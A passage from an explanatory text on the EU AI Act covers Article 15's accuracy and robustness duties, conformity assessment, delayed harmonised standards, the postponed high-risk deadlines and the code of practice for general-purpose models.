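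Article 15 sets requirements for the finished product. The model must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout its life. The company must state the model's accuracy in the instructions. The model must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings, and a backup can provide some of this resilience. It also needs protection against attacks, including tampered training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes.

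The Act sets no limit on how many leaks the model may miss. One number could hardly suit both a leak detector and a program that marks exams, so the company has to choose a threshold and defend it. In regulatory terms, the Act sets a performance goal but relies on the company's own management to decide what it means.

Under the AI Act, the provider of most stand-alone systems, including the leak detector, examines its own quality system and technical documents and declares that the product complies. National authorities can investigate later. An independent "notified body" must assess some biometric systems, such as those that identify faces, if the provider has not fully applied the relevant standards. It examines the quality system and the technical documents, and can run its own tests if the provider's are not good enough. Products such as medical devices go through the outside assessment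 that their own laws already require, which then also covers the AI Act's requirements.

Self-assessment is cheaper and does not make companies wait for scarce assessors. But the same company chooses the threshold, runs the test and signs the declaration, so outsiders may not notice a weak test until something goes wrong. A company that wants others to trust its declaration should have someone independent collect the test data, even though the Act does not require this.

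Harmonised standards are meant to make these duties more concrete. A company that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Established safety standards are not automatically harmonised. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) pointed out that even IEC 61508 was not a harmonised standard under any EU product law. European committees have been writing new harmonised standards for the AI Act, but the work fell behind schedule. The draft on quality management was the first to go out for public comment, in October 2025.

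The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have standards and guidelines first, and that work on the standards was continuing. Until the standards are ready, the leak-detection company can prepare its records and tests but cannot be sure they will qualify for the presumption of conformity.

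The high-risk requirements do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, but the EU has to take the requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors. The runway company will therefore meet Article 15 mainly through EASA's rules.

Developers of general-purpose models, which can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, have separate duties that began to apply in August 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice explains how to meet them, and its safety chapter covers only the most capable models. A developer following that chapter is expected to write a company-wide safety framework that sets out which risks it will assess, what level of risk it will accept and who is responsible. It is also expected to evaluate each model, normally with some evaluations by independent outsiders, and to send a report to the AI Office before release. The evaluations look for specified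 dangers, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A model with so many uses has no operational design domain from which anyone could draw a representative sample, so even good results are weak evidence of how often the model will fail in ordinary use.
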